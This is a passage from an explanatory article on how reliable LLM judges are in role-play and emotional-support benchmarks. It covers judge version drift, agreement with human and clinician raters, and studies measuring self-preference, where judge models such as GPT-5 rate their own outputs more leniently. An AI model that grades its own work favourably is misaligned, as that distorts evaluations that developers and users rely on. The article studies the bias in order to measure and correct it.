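It would be convenient if a benchmark could always add five points and carry on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which is based on 14,882 judge calls, found that a new version can also change the order of the items or stop telling them apart, and that newer versions aren't consistently harsher or more lenient. It recommends keeping a fixed set of old outputs, called anchors, and having the new judge score them before anything else. With three anchor transcripts, the results might look like this:

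| Transcript | Old judge | New judge: shifted | New judge: reordered | New judge: flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | 52 | 71 |
| B | 70 | 62 | 74 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| What to do | | Add 8 points | Rejudge every transcript | Don't use this judge |

A proper check would need many more than three, drawn from the benchmark's own scenarios. Rejudging is affordable if the transcripts were saved. At EQ-Bench 3's prices, rescoring 40 models on the rubric would cost around $60, and repeating their pairwise placements would cost $400 to $800.

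### Repeatable and wrong

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be bad, as a program that gives every transcript an 8 would be. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small judges score every answer three times and measured their consistency separately from their agreement with people.

A real judge can consistently miss a particular kind of mistake. If it overlooks the phone socket in Bridie's 1911 lighthouse on all ten readings, it agrees with itself 100% of the time, but all ten scores are wrong.

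## How far judges agree with human raters

A judge model could read a transcript ten times and miss the same error each time, such as a phone socket in a 1911 lighthouse, that a human reader would probably notice. Benchmark designers therefore compare their judges' ratings with human ratings. But people often disagree about role-play transcripts too, so we need to know how well human raters agree with each other before asking how well a judge agrees with them.

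### Two human graders and a judge

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared human graders with each other and with GPT-5. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each of 56 conversations on eight of Spiral-Bench's behaviours. The audit covered GPT-4o and GPT-5, each in the ChatGPT app and through the API, with 14 conversations per setup. The acknowledgements list 17 undergraduates for this work, so the "first" and "second" graders were presumably different people in different conversations. Paech, who created Spiral-Bench, is a co-author.

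The table shows how strongly the graders' totals for each behaviour correlated from reply to reply.

| Behaviour | Judge and first grader | Judge and second grader | The two graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help referral | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Escalation | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Pushback | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Sycophancy | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| De-escalation | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
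| Redirection | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Harmful advice | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| All eight pooled | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Help referral is easy to grade because a reply usually either mentions a crisis line or doesn't. Grading harmful advice requires an opinion about what would harm the particular user, and such advice was also rare in three of the four setups. Agreement between the human raters on harmful advice was only 0.09, so one rater's score barely predicts the other's. GPT-5's low correlations with human scores for harmful advice are weak evidence that it judges poorly, because the raters hardly shared a standard for it to match.

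On nearly every behaviour, GPT-5 agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. It's tempting to conclude that GPT-5 was the best grader of the three. To see what actually follows, suppose that each person's score is a shared assessment plus independent noise, and that both people are equally noisy. If their scores correlate at 0.41, each person's scores correlate with the shared assessment at

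√0.41 = 0.64

The judge's correlation with a person should then equal 0.64 times its correlation with the shared assessment. The judge's correlation with a person was about 0.51, so its correlation with the shared assessment is 0.51/0.64, or about 0.79.

On these assumptions, GPT-5 was less noisy than a single undergraduate. But the shared assessment is whatever the two people had in common, which can include mistakes. For example, longer replies contain more text to flag, which raises all three correlations whether or not the flags are right. One assistant wrote that a reply had seemed to reinforce a delusion because of its "fancy language", but on a closer reading only repeated itself. A judge that made the same error would have agreed with the assistant's first impression.

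GPT-5's lead also depends on the statistic. It shrinks with rank correlations, which are 0.51 and 0.48 between GPT-5 and the two people, and 0.46 between the people. For whether a behaviour appeared in a reply at all, Cohen's kappa is 0.44 and 0.41 between GPT-5 and the two people, and 0.42 between the people. On delusion reinforcement, the people agreed with each other more (0.48) than either did with GPT-5 (0.38 and 0.42). So most of GPT-5's advantage came from how many instances it counted and how strong it rated them.

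The number of human raters also affects the correlation. Under the same simple model, a judge that correlates at 0.51 with one person would correlate at 0.69 with the average of five, because averaging removes some of the noise in human ratings. This makes it hard to compare studies that use different numbers of raters. In 2024, for example, Gusev reported strong correlations on several criteria between PingPong's judges and five human annotators. That was useful early evidence that the method could work, but the judges tested are now two years old.

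Despite this disagreement, the audit's main results were the same whichever grader it used, because the differences between the setups were large. By the human grades, the four risky behaviours had a combined intensity of 12.70 per reply for GPT-4o through the API and 7.40 in the app, compared with 1.95 and 2.26 for GPT-5. Each figure averages about 280 replies, so much of the random disagreement cancels out. The gap between GPT-5's two figures is smaller than the standard error of either one, and neither the human grades nor the judge's could reliably show which was higher.

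### Votes on single replies and on whole dialogues

The first core finding listed on RP-Bench's website is that model judges disagree with humans. The evidence comes from a community arena where visitors choose the better of two single replies. Visitors cast 2,013 votes, 338 people in all, and 1,857 votes remained after suspicious ones were filtered out. The resulting ranking has a weak negative correlation with every judge-based ranking RP-Bench tested.

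In RP-Bench's second vote, 116 people compared full 12-turn dialogues from deliberately difficult scenarios, casting 434 votes on 167 pairs. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had also scored whole sessions. The intervals below are rough estimates based on the number of models.

| | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Votes used | 1,857 | 434 |
| Models with both a human rating and a judge score | 11 | 20 |
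| Rank correlation with the judge's 1–5 scores | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| Approximate 95% interval | −0.68 to 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.77 |

Each table on the site begins with a mislabelled row that combines one model's name with other models' figures. The remaining rows reproduce both correlations.

The headline relies on the first column, which is weak evidence. With only 11 models, a correlation of −0.14 is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to fairly good agreement. The human ratings also range only from 1472 to 1534, so the top model should beat the bottom one just 59% of the time. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 338, and chance alone would move a typical rating by around 19 points, nearly as much as the 21-point standard deviation of the 11 ratings. With this much noise in the human ranking, even a perfect judge might not correlate with it.

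The comparison is also unfair because the judge read whole sessions while the voters read one reply. When people read whole dialogues, they agreed moderately with the judge, and both ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and Opus 4.6 second. A better headline would be that single replies caused the disagreement, since the two groups of voters didn't agree with each other either. The site reports the whole-dialogue result, but below a headline that contradicts it.

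With a correlation of 0.50, the judge and the voters still disagree a lot. The judge ranks GLM 5.1 6th and the voters rank it 19th, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is 13th with the judge and 4th with the voters. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human ranking, because each model received only 26 to 65 votes and the 95% interval for its rating is more than 300 points wide.

Some of the agreement may also come from a shared liking for length. With the correlations for reply length given earlier (0.46 for the judge and 0.60 for the voters), the standard formula for holding a third variable constant gives

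(0.50 − 0.46 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.46²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.31

With 20 models, 0.31 isn't clearly different from zero. The adjustment may overcorrect, since length can also reflect quality, but it shows how much of the apparent agreement could be due to length.

The voters were self-selected and averaged about six votes each in the first arena and fewer than four in the second. RP-Bench warns that its findings reflect these voters' taste and shouldn't be read as universal role-play quality. Their taste is arguably the right one to measure for a leaderboard aimed at hobbyists.

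### Counsellors and doctors

Hobbyists may not know how a chatbot should respond to someone with mania, so several benchmarks for emotional support have compared their judges with raters who have professional or academic training.

The experts in ESC-Judge were two PhD-level annotators. The judge agreed with them on 83% to 86% of decisions, depending on the stage of helping, but these rates are imprecise because each stage had only 27 to 29 decisions. In the exploration stage, the judge matched the annotators on 24 of 28, which is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%.

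Madani and Srihari also report agreement on each of the nine dimensions. It was 91% for empathic understanding but only 58% for whether the chatbot noticed that the person was ready for a new insight. A coin toss would have scored 50%, since ties were discarded. Empathy is often visible in the wording of a reply, while readiness has to be inferred from hints such as confusion or ambivalence. Agreement on the individual decisions, before they are combined into a verdict for each stage, is 88% for exploration, 74% for action and 73% for insight.

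*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check. In its system, SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and tries to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 exchanges, each with one user message and one reply, from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). Some exchanges had several raters, for a total of 488 ratings.

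The judge's scores correlated with the doctors' at 0.49, and the doctors' scores correlated with each other at 0.41. Both figures are almost the same as for the Princeton undergraduates. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. That is fair if "reliable" means consistent with other raters, but the doctors and the judge could still share blind spots.

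The doctors and the judge also worked from similar instructions. The sheet that Weilnhammer and colleagues gave the doctors listed behaviours to mark down, such as validating paranoia, giving excessive reassurance and romanticising symptoms, all of which are also in the judge's rubric. It included a worked example in which someone believes that the driver of a white van is monitoring them because they are important, and the chatbot praises their awareness. Sharing instructions is a sensible way to test whether a judge applies a rubric correctly, but it makes the study a weaker test of whether doctors would have chosen that rubric.

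Other details make the 0.49 correlation harder to interpret. The sample had roughly equal numbers of exchanges at each of the judge's ten score levels. If ordinary conversations contain fewer extreme cases, the correlation on them would probably be lower. The calculation also removed differences in how harsh each doctor was overall. None of the ten doctors who named a specialty was a mental health specialist; six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist.

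Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist and the study's first author, rated 270 whole conversations and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.73 with the judge. This is much better agreement, and Weilnhammer could see each exchange in context. But Weilnhammer had also helped select the 13 mental health dimensions, so the result mainly shows that the judge scores conversations as one of its designers intended.

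### Agreement after training

Human raters can agree with each other much better than this. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a benchmark in which simulated users with different levels of suicide risk talk to a chatbot. Six experienced clinicians trained on the rubric and practised until their ratings were calibrated. Three of them then rated each of 90 conversations on five dimensions.

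The rubric helps because its questions are specific. For instance, to assess whether a chatbot confirmed the risk, a rater checks whether it asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Four judge models used the same 30-item form as the clinicians. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and between 0.77 and 0.82 for the judge models against the clinicians' consensus.

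We can't directly compare an alpha of 0.77 for categories with a correlation of 0.41 for scores, but the training and the concrete criteria probably explain much of the difference. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* suggests that more training and fewer overlapping behaviours would have raised agreement among its graders. People sometimes disagree because the rubric is vague, not because the question has no answer.

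Serious errors can occur despite this good agreement. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the best and worst ratings. The judges missed 15% to 23% of the consensus ratings in the harmful category, depending on the model. A benchmark meant to catch dangerous replies should report this miss rate alongside its alpha, because the many easy cases can keep alpha high even when a judge misses harmful ones.

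Agreement also depended on the chatbot being tested. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha was 0.92 on GPT-4o's conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's, though there were only 30 conversations per chatbot. During practice, the clinicians had also been less consistent on chatbots with longer, more multifaceted replies. If newer models tend to write such replies, a judge validated on older models may be less accurate than designers think.

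Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, employed both the clinicians and most of the researchers. According to *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the team had already adjusted the judge once to make it stricter, because an earlier version rated chatbots more leniently than clinicians did. A correlation would not have revealed this leniency, because adding two points to all of the judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. Designers have to compare the scores themselves to find out whether a judge is too lenient.

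### What the person in the conversation wanted

In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) asked people about their own conversations, whereas the undergraduates, voters and doctors all read conversations they took no part in. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with chatbots about topics such as debt, breakups and hobbies, without knowing which model they were talking to. They rated their mood before and after each conversation and could tag emotional shifts during it.

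Afterwards, the participants went through the conversation turn by turn and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot had given advice before asking anything. They answered each question twice, once for what the chatbot did and once for what they would have preferred. The chatbot then wrote a second reply using those preferences, and each participant wrote a third and compared all three.

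Eleven newer models read the transcripts and tried to predict these answers. All of them were more accurate at describing what the chatbot had done (at least 83%) than at predicting what the participant wanted (77% to 83%). They found it harder still to choose which of two replies the participant preferred. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 65%, and three models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

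These results come from models predicting one person's answers, which differs from scoring a transcript against a rubric. But scoring empathy is a similar problem, because a reply that seems warm to every other reader can still annoy the user who received it, so the judge has to infer whether that user wanted a plan or just someone to listen.

Human outsiders weren't clearly better. In a pilot on seven of the conversations, three annotators chose the participant's preferred reply 50% to 72% of the time and predicted 74% to 81% of the preferred behaviours. If this holds on a larger sample, a judge could agree perfectly with outside annotators and still often be wrong about what the user prefers.

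In the comparison of replies, one of the three replies was the participant's own, and people may prefer their own words. A model that picks the more polished reply would then lose points for not guessing which one the participant wrote. The sample is also small, and three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations.

The models' score for recognising emotions, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 0.31 to 0.20 for participants who reported a mental health diagnosis. There were only five such participants, so personal differences could explain much of the gap. The result is still worrying for judges of emotional support, since these are some of the users such benchmarks are most meant to protect.

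### Bystander, expert or participant

Suppose a real person plays the shipwrecked passenger, and Bridie offers the socket by the door. The player laughs and carries on. A voter who reads the dialogue later may also find it funny, or may not notice it. A historian of lighthouses would mark it as an obvious mistake. The player's opinion should count most when the criterion is entertainment, and the historian's when it is consistency with 1911.

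There are good reasons to give participants priority over outside raters in emotional support. Only they know whether they felt understood, and two people can reasonably want opposite things from the same message. Averaging outside opinions would reduce that difference to noise.

But participants can also want things that hurt them. The user in Spiral-Bench who thinks the lifts are obeying their thoughts might give the highest rating to a chatbot that agrees. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel better each time a chatbot promises that nothing bad will happen, even though repeated reassurance can keep the disorder going. A trained clinician's judgment should outweigh the user's satisfaction in cases of delusions and suicide risk. But the clinician is still predicting harm from a transcript, and none of these studies followed real users to check those predictions.

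Bystanders are the easiest raters to recruit, and they are good enough for anything most readers can see, such as whether a reply mentioned a crisis line. They are a weaker standard for harmful advice, on which the undergraduates barely agreed, and for unspoken wishes, which AttuneBench's outside raters often misread.

Most role-play benchmarks can't use the participant's verdict, because their participant is a simulated user. A simulated user such as Kimi K2 could rate how supportive a chatbot was, but that would only add another model's judgement. Designers could instead test the judge on a fixed set of real conversations that participants have annotated, then use it on simulated ones. AttuneBench paid $20 an hour plus bonuses for conversations expected to take 30 to 90 minutes each, so 200 conversations would cost roughly $2,000 to $6,000 before bonuses. Repeating that for every new model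 would be too expensive, but a benchmark would only need to do so when its judge or rubric changes.

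## How self-preference is measured and how large it is

Agreement with human raters measures how often a judge is right, but not which models benefit from its mistakes. When the judge or a related model is also on the leaderboard, a concern is self-preference, the judge's tendency to rate its own output more favourably, relative to its quality, than the output of unrelated models. Family preference is the same tendency towards other models from the judge's developer or model line.

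Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that judges well may also perform well. Suppose a judge compares its own transcripts with another model's across 100 scenarios and picks its own in 70. If its transcripts were better in 70 scenarios, there may be no bias. If they were better in 50, it picked its own 20 times too many, and if they were better in 80, it picked its own 10 times too few. The win rate is 70% in all three cases, so measuring bias requires an outside estimate of quality. The studies below get that estimate in different ways, and all of them use questions, code or medical advice instead of role-play.

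### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a panel of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the reference, which they call the gold judgment. Their bias score is

judge's win rate for itself − gold win rate for the same answers

The test used 500 questions from each of three datasets. On one of these, AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same answers, preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The gold rate for Qwen was 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did. With 500 questions, though, the 2.2-point gap between Qwen's rate and the gold rate could easily be noise.

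The score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. If σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, δ is the true gap in quality and b is the bonus a judge gives itself, the expected score is

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

With b = 0.5, a judge's win rate rises by 12 percentage points against an equal opponent but by only 2 against one it already beats 95% of the time.

To check the gold panel, people compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. They gave the larger model 63% of the wins and the panel gave it 66%, but the people and the panel agreed on only 74 pairs. The panel's averages are therefore more trustworthy than its individual verdicts.

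Small models had the largest bias scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a judge that picks winners at random gives itself half the wins, so a weak model that should win only 5% of comparisons would score 45 points without favouring itself.

### Adjusting for quality with human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, avoid that problem by comparing how a judge scores its own answers with how it scores other models' answers of similar quality. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people rate each one on six dimensions. The same nine models then scored the answers. Leaving out some constants, their regression is

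judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative)

Here γ is the self-preference and λ is the family preference. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. A judge that is lenient with everyone has a higher constant, which doesn't count as bias.

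GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured outputs from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.90 and 1. That was about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also PingPong's judges. On PingPong's five-point scale, 0.02 would equal at least 0.08, or 0.04 after averaging with a second judge that had no such bias. We don't know whether the bias is that large in role-play, but even half that averaged effect would match Claude's 0.02 lead over Llama 3.1 405B for first place in English.

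Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the human scores can create false self-preference. If a judge's answers are better by 0.04 but noise halves the regression's estimate of β, the regression attributes only 0.02 of the gap to quality and the other 0.02 to bias. That much noise is plausible, since Krippendorff's alpha between the raters averaged 0.28, which would leave nearly half the variation in a three-person average as noise. However, the results were similar when scores from an uninvolved model family replaced the human ones.

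A similar problem arises when the judge has a preference that the raters don't share. If a judge favors bullet points and also writes a lot of them, the regression counts that as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also left out overly subjective requests, such as "Tell me a joke", so they would presumably have left out role-play too.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another approach uses only pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models answer 100 single-turn requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25.

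Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they showed it pairs of equally good answers from two other models, named one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often it chose the target both times. The bias is the first rate minus the second.

| Judge | Chose its own answer twice | Chose the outside target twice | Bias (points) |
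|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no preference either way.

The size of the bias is harder to compare between judges, because it depends on how often each one gives the same verdict in both orders. Llama-3.2-3B looks perfectly fair only because it almost never gives the same verdict in both. DeepSeek-R1's baseline was 10.5%, so its −9.7 could hardly have been lower and doesn't show that its bias is milder than Claude's, which measured −22.9.

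"Equal quality" is also approximate. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the 0.25 cut-off, so some judges may have noticed real differences that the scores missed. Three human experts' quality groupings matched the equal-or-unequal labels for 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult. Results by type of task are less dependable. For text generation, the type closest to role-play, Gemma-3-27B's bias is −0.12 in one of the paper's tables and +0.117 in another.

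### Counting undeserved passes

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study judges that answer yes-or-no questions, as TRACE Bench's judge does. They look only at criteria that an output really failed and count how often the judge passed it anyway. They call this the overestimation rate. The self-preference ratio is

overestimation rate for the judge's own output / average overestimation rate for unrelated models

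Suppose a judge checks several models' performances as Bridie, the lighthouse keeper, against a long list of criteria, and we know the correct answers.

| Whose output | Criteria failed | Passed anyway | Overestimation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| A model from the same family | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Unrelated model A | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Unrelated model B | 100 | 10 | 10% |

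The unrelated models average 15%, so the self-preference ratio is 30/15, or 2. The family ratio is 20/15, or 1.33. A judge that wrongly passed 60% of every model's failures would have a ratio of 1, even though it would be a very poor judge.

Pombal and colleagues calculated these ratios for 12 judges on three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems with 5,685 tests that the code either passes or fails. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria that range from factual accuracy to tone. It has no answer key for new outputs, so a majority vote of five judges from different families served as the reference.

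| Judge | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, HealthBench | Shift in own HealthBench score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
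| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |

Objective criteria didn't prevent self-preference. On code, where tests determine correctness, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's IFEval ratio of 1.47 is based on 32 failed criteria and has a 95% interval of 0.48 to 2.53.

On HealthBench, six judges had ratios clearly above 1, four had ratios clearly below 1, and two had ratios not clearly different from 1. Neither Llama judge favoured itself. The reference panel included one judge from each family, which could hide some bias. Excluding the judge's own family from the panel raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26, but hardly changed the others.

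Family preference mostly followed the same pattern. On HealthBench, GPT-5's family ratio was 1.37 and Gemma 3 4B's was 1.22, while both Llama judges were below 0.8. On code, GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 8.95 for GPT-5, the only other model from its family in the study, and 5.97 for itself.

The last column of the table shows how far each judge moved its own score, on a 100-point scale, after subtracting its general leniency. It can disagree with the ratio because it also reflects criteria that the judge wrongly failed and the weight of each criterion. Gemma 3 4B has the largest shift, at 10.9 points. This looks much more like family preference than the effect of a weak judge pushing all scores towards the middle, which would also help weak models such as Gemma 3 4B. It gave its larger Gemma relatives 8.5 and 5.8 extra points, but gave the two Llama models only 0.5 and 1.6, although their reference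 scores were even lower than its own.

GPT-5's self-preference bonus of 4.6 points wouldn't have changed which model came first, because GPT-5 already led the reference ranking by about eight points. Lower in the ranking, where scores are closer together, a bonus of that size could move a model several places.

Some HealthBench topics increased self-preference more than others. When a criterion concerned emergency referrals, the odds of an undeserved pass rose about twice as much for the judge's own output as for other models' output. For conversations about communication, the estimate was 6.5 times as much, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 38. Emotional-support benchmarks score similar behavior, such as whether a chatbot refers a user in crisis to help.

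### Pairwise comparison is worse

Pombal and colleagues also had the open-weight judges assess the same IFEval answers by several methods. Self-preference was considerably stronger in pairwise comparisons than when the judge checked criteria or scored one answer at a time. They suggest that a judge can recognize its own answer more easily when it appears next to another model's.

Role-play benchmarks such as EQ-Bench 3 rely on pairwise comparison to separate the best models, so it may add more favouritism where the gaps between models are smallest. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't fix this, because a judge can favour its own transcript in either position. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even though they judged in both orders.

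Checking each criterion in a separate call produced slightly more self-preference than checking them all in one call, although Sunkavalli found that separate calls reduce the halo effect.

### What GPT-5's ratio of 20 means

A ratio of 20 suggests that GPT-5 is an outrageously biased judge of code. The underlying counts are less dramatic.

| Judge | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio |
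|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38%) | 1.9% on average | 20.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 396 of 1,042 (38%) | 22.3% on average | 1.7 |

Both judges missed 38% of their own failures. GPT-5's ratio is 12 times as high as the other judge's because GPT-5 missed only 1.9% of the failures by unrelated models. If it had missed 4% of those, its ratio would have been about 9.5, even though it would still have missed 38% of its own.

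Self-preference raises Haiku's final score slightly more than GPT-5's, because Haiku failed more tests. GPT-5 failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests (5.9%), so passing its own failures 36 percentage points more often than other models' adds about 2.1 points to its score. Haiku failed 18.3% of the tests, so its smaller gap of 16 points adds about 2.9.

GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, since a stronger model makes subtler mistakes. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 when it was GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 when it was Qwen3 235B. Difficulty therefore explains much of the original ratio of 20, but not all of it. However, two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, and GPT-5 may be especially likely to miss a bug that comes from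 its own misreading of the problem.

### The case that most of it isn't favouritism

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. Models that did better on the tasks were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. These stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own.

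But when Qwen's answer was the wrong one, Qwen still chose it 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because Qwen was seldom wrong. For example, if exactly one model is right on each of 1,000 problems, Qwen might be right on 960 and wrong on 40. If it chose its own answer on 950 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, then 950 of its 984 votes for itself, or about 97%, would be correct.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even the 86% isn't good evidence of self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem will often fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore replace the judge's own losing answer with a losing answer from another model and ask it to choose again. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

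chance of picking its own worse answer − chance of picking another model's worse answer

They applied this control to data from four earlier studies, including *Beyond the Surface*. The results for Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval show how much the control matters.

| Judge | Picked its own worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
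| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model's choices were close to random. Chen, Wang and colleagues had concluded that larger models favour themselves less, but here the excess grows with model size. Larger models make fewer bad choices, and favouritism explains a larger share of them.

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The plain-language summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* overstates this by describing self-preference as absent in 89.6% of reported instances, when 89.6% is the average reduction in its size. That average includes 16 of 50 results in which the judge favored its own bad answer less than the substitute, which made the reduction greater than 100%. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

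I find the argument convincing against any measure that only counts how often a judge wrongly picks itself. It is weaker against Pombal and colleagues' ratio, which already divides by the judge's errors on other models' failures, and against Yang and colleagues' baseline of outside pairs. Those studies still find self-preference in some judges and the opposite in others.

### Does either argument apply to role-play?

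Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to extend to subjective tasks, because the likely causes come from the model's training. The bias may extend, but the finding that strong models are usually right when they prefer their own answers is harder to apply to role-play. A mathematics answer is right or wrong whatever the judge prefers, while the quality of role-play depends on what readers or users want. If training has made a model favour lyrical prose, it may write Bridie lyrically and then score her higher because of the same preference. That is good judging for readers who share the preference, but self-preference for those who want her short and gruff, as the character card describes her.

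Roytburg and colleagues' argument relies on knowing which tasks the judge failed. We could approximate that by using human votes to find scenes in which people preferred a third model's Bridie to both the judge's and another model's, then checking whether the judge treats its own losing transcripts more leniently than the other model's. But people often disagree about such scenes, so some of the losing transcripts wouldn't be worse than the winners. If the judge is a strong role-player, more of its own losses would be near misses, and any extra leniency could again reflect quality rather than self-preference.

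Poor judging seems to explain less of the measured self-preference on open-ended tasks than on mathematics problems. Controlling for it removed 99% of measured self-preference on mathematics problems, but 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on questions about truthfulness. However, other models produced the labels for the latter two datasets, so some of the remaining self-preference could be labelling error.

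A judge's self-preference can vary by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself on code but not on HealthBench, and Yang and colleagues found that it strongly favoured other models' answers to everyday requests. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favoured itself in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data. None of these results can safely be used to correct scores on a benchmark such as EQ-Bench 3, whose default judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bias would have to be measured on the benchmark's own transcripts.

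### RP-Bench's Claude judge

RP-Bench's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and Opus 4.6 second, and so did the people voting on whole dialogues. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would share their top two models once in 190 times. The judge's top two therefore aren't good evidence that it prefers models from its own family. They can't be evidence of self-preference, because Sonnet 4 wasn't one of the tested models.

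The human votes don't rule out self-preference by the judge either. Opus 4.7's human rating of 1626 rests on 26 votes, and its 95% interval runs from 1416 to 1847. A rating at the bottom of that range would put it 17th of the 20 models. The voters and the judge may also both favor long replies, and the two Opus models write some of the longest.

The judge scored the three Claude models about 0.15 points higher on its 1–5 scale than other models with the same human rating. This rough estimate comes from a simple version of Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, with the human ratings as the measure of quality. The 95% interval is roughly −0.05 to 0.36, so the true bonus could be zero, and noise in the human ratings probably inflates the estimate. If the bonus were real, removing it would drop Opus 4.7 from first place to joint third in the judge's ranking.

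A cheap next step would be to have a judge from another developer rescore the same sessions. If the Claude models then did worse relative to the other models, the difference would have to come from the judges, since the transcripts would be identical. We would still need more human votes to tell whether the Claude judge had been too generous or the new one too harsh.

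## Why judges favour their own style and what reduces it

A Claude judge might favour Claude's role-play because it recognises the writing, because it finds the writing easy to predict, or because training gave both models the same preferences. Benchmark designers need to know which cause is at work, since a remedy for one may not affect the others.

### Recognising its own text

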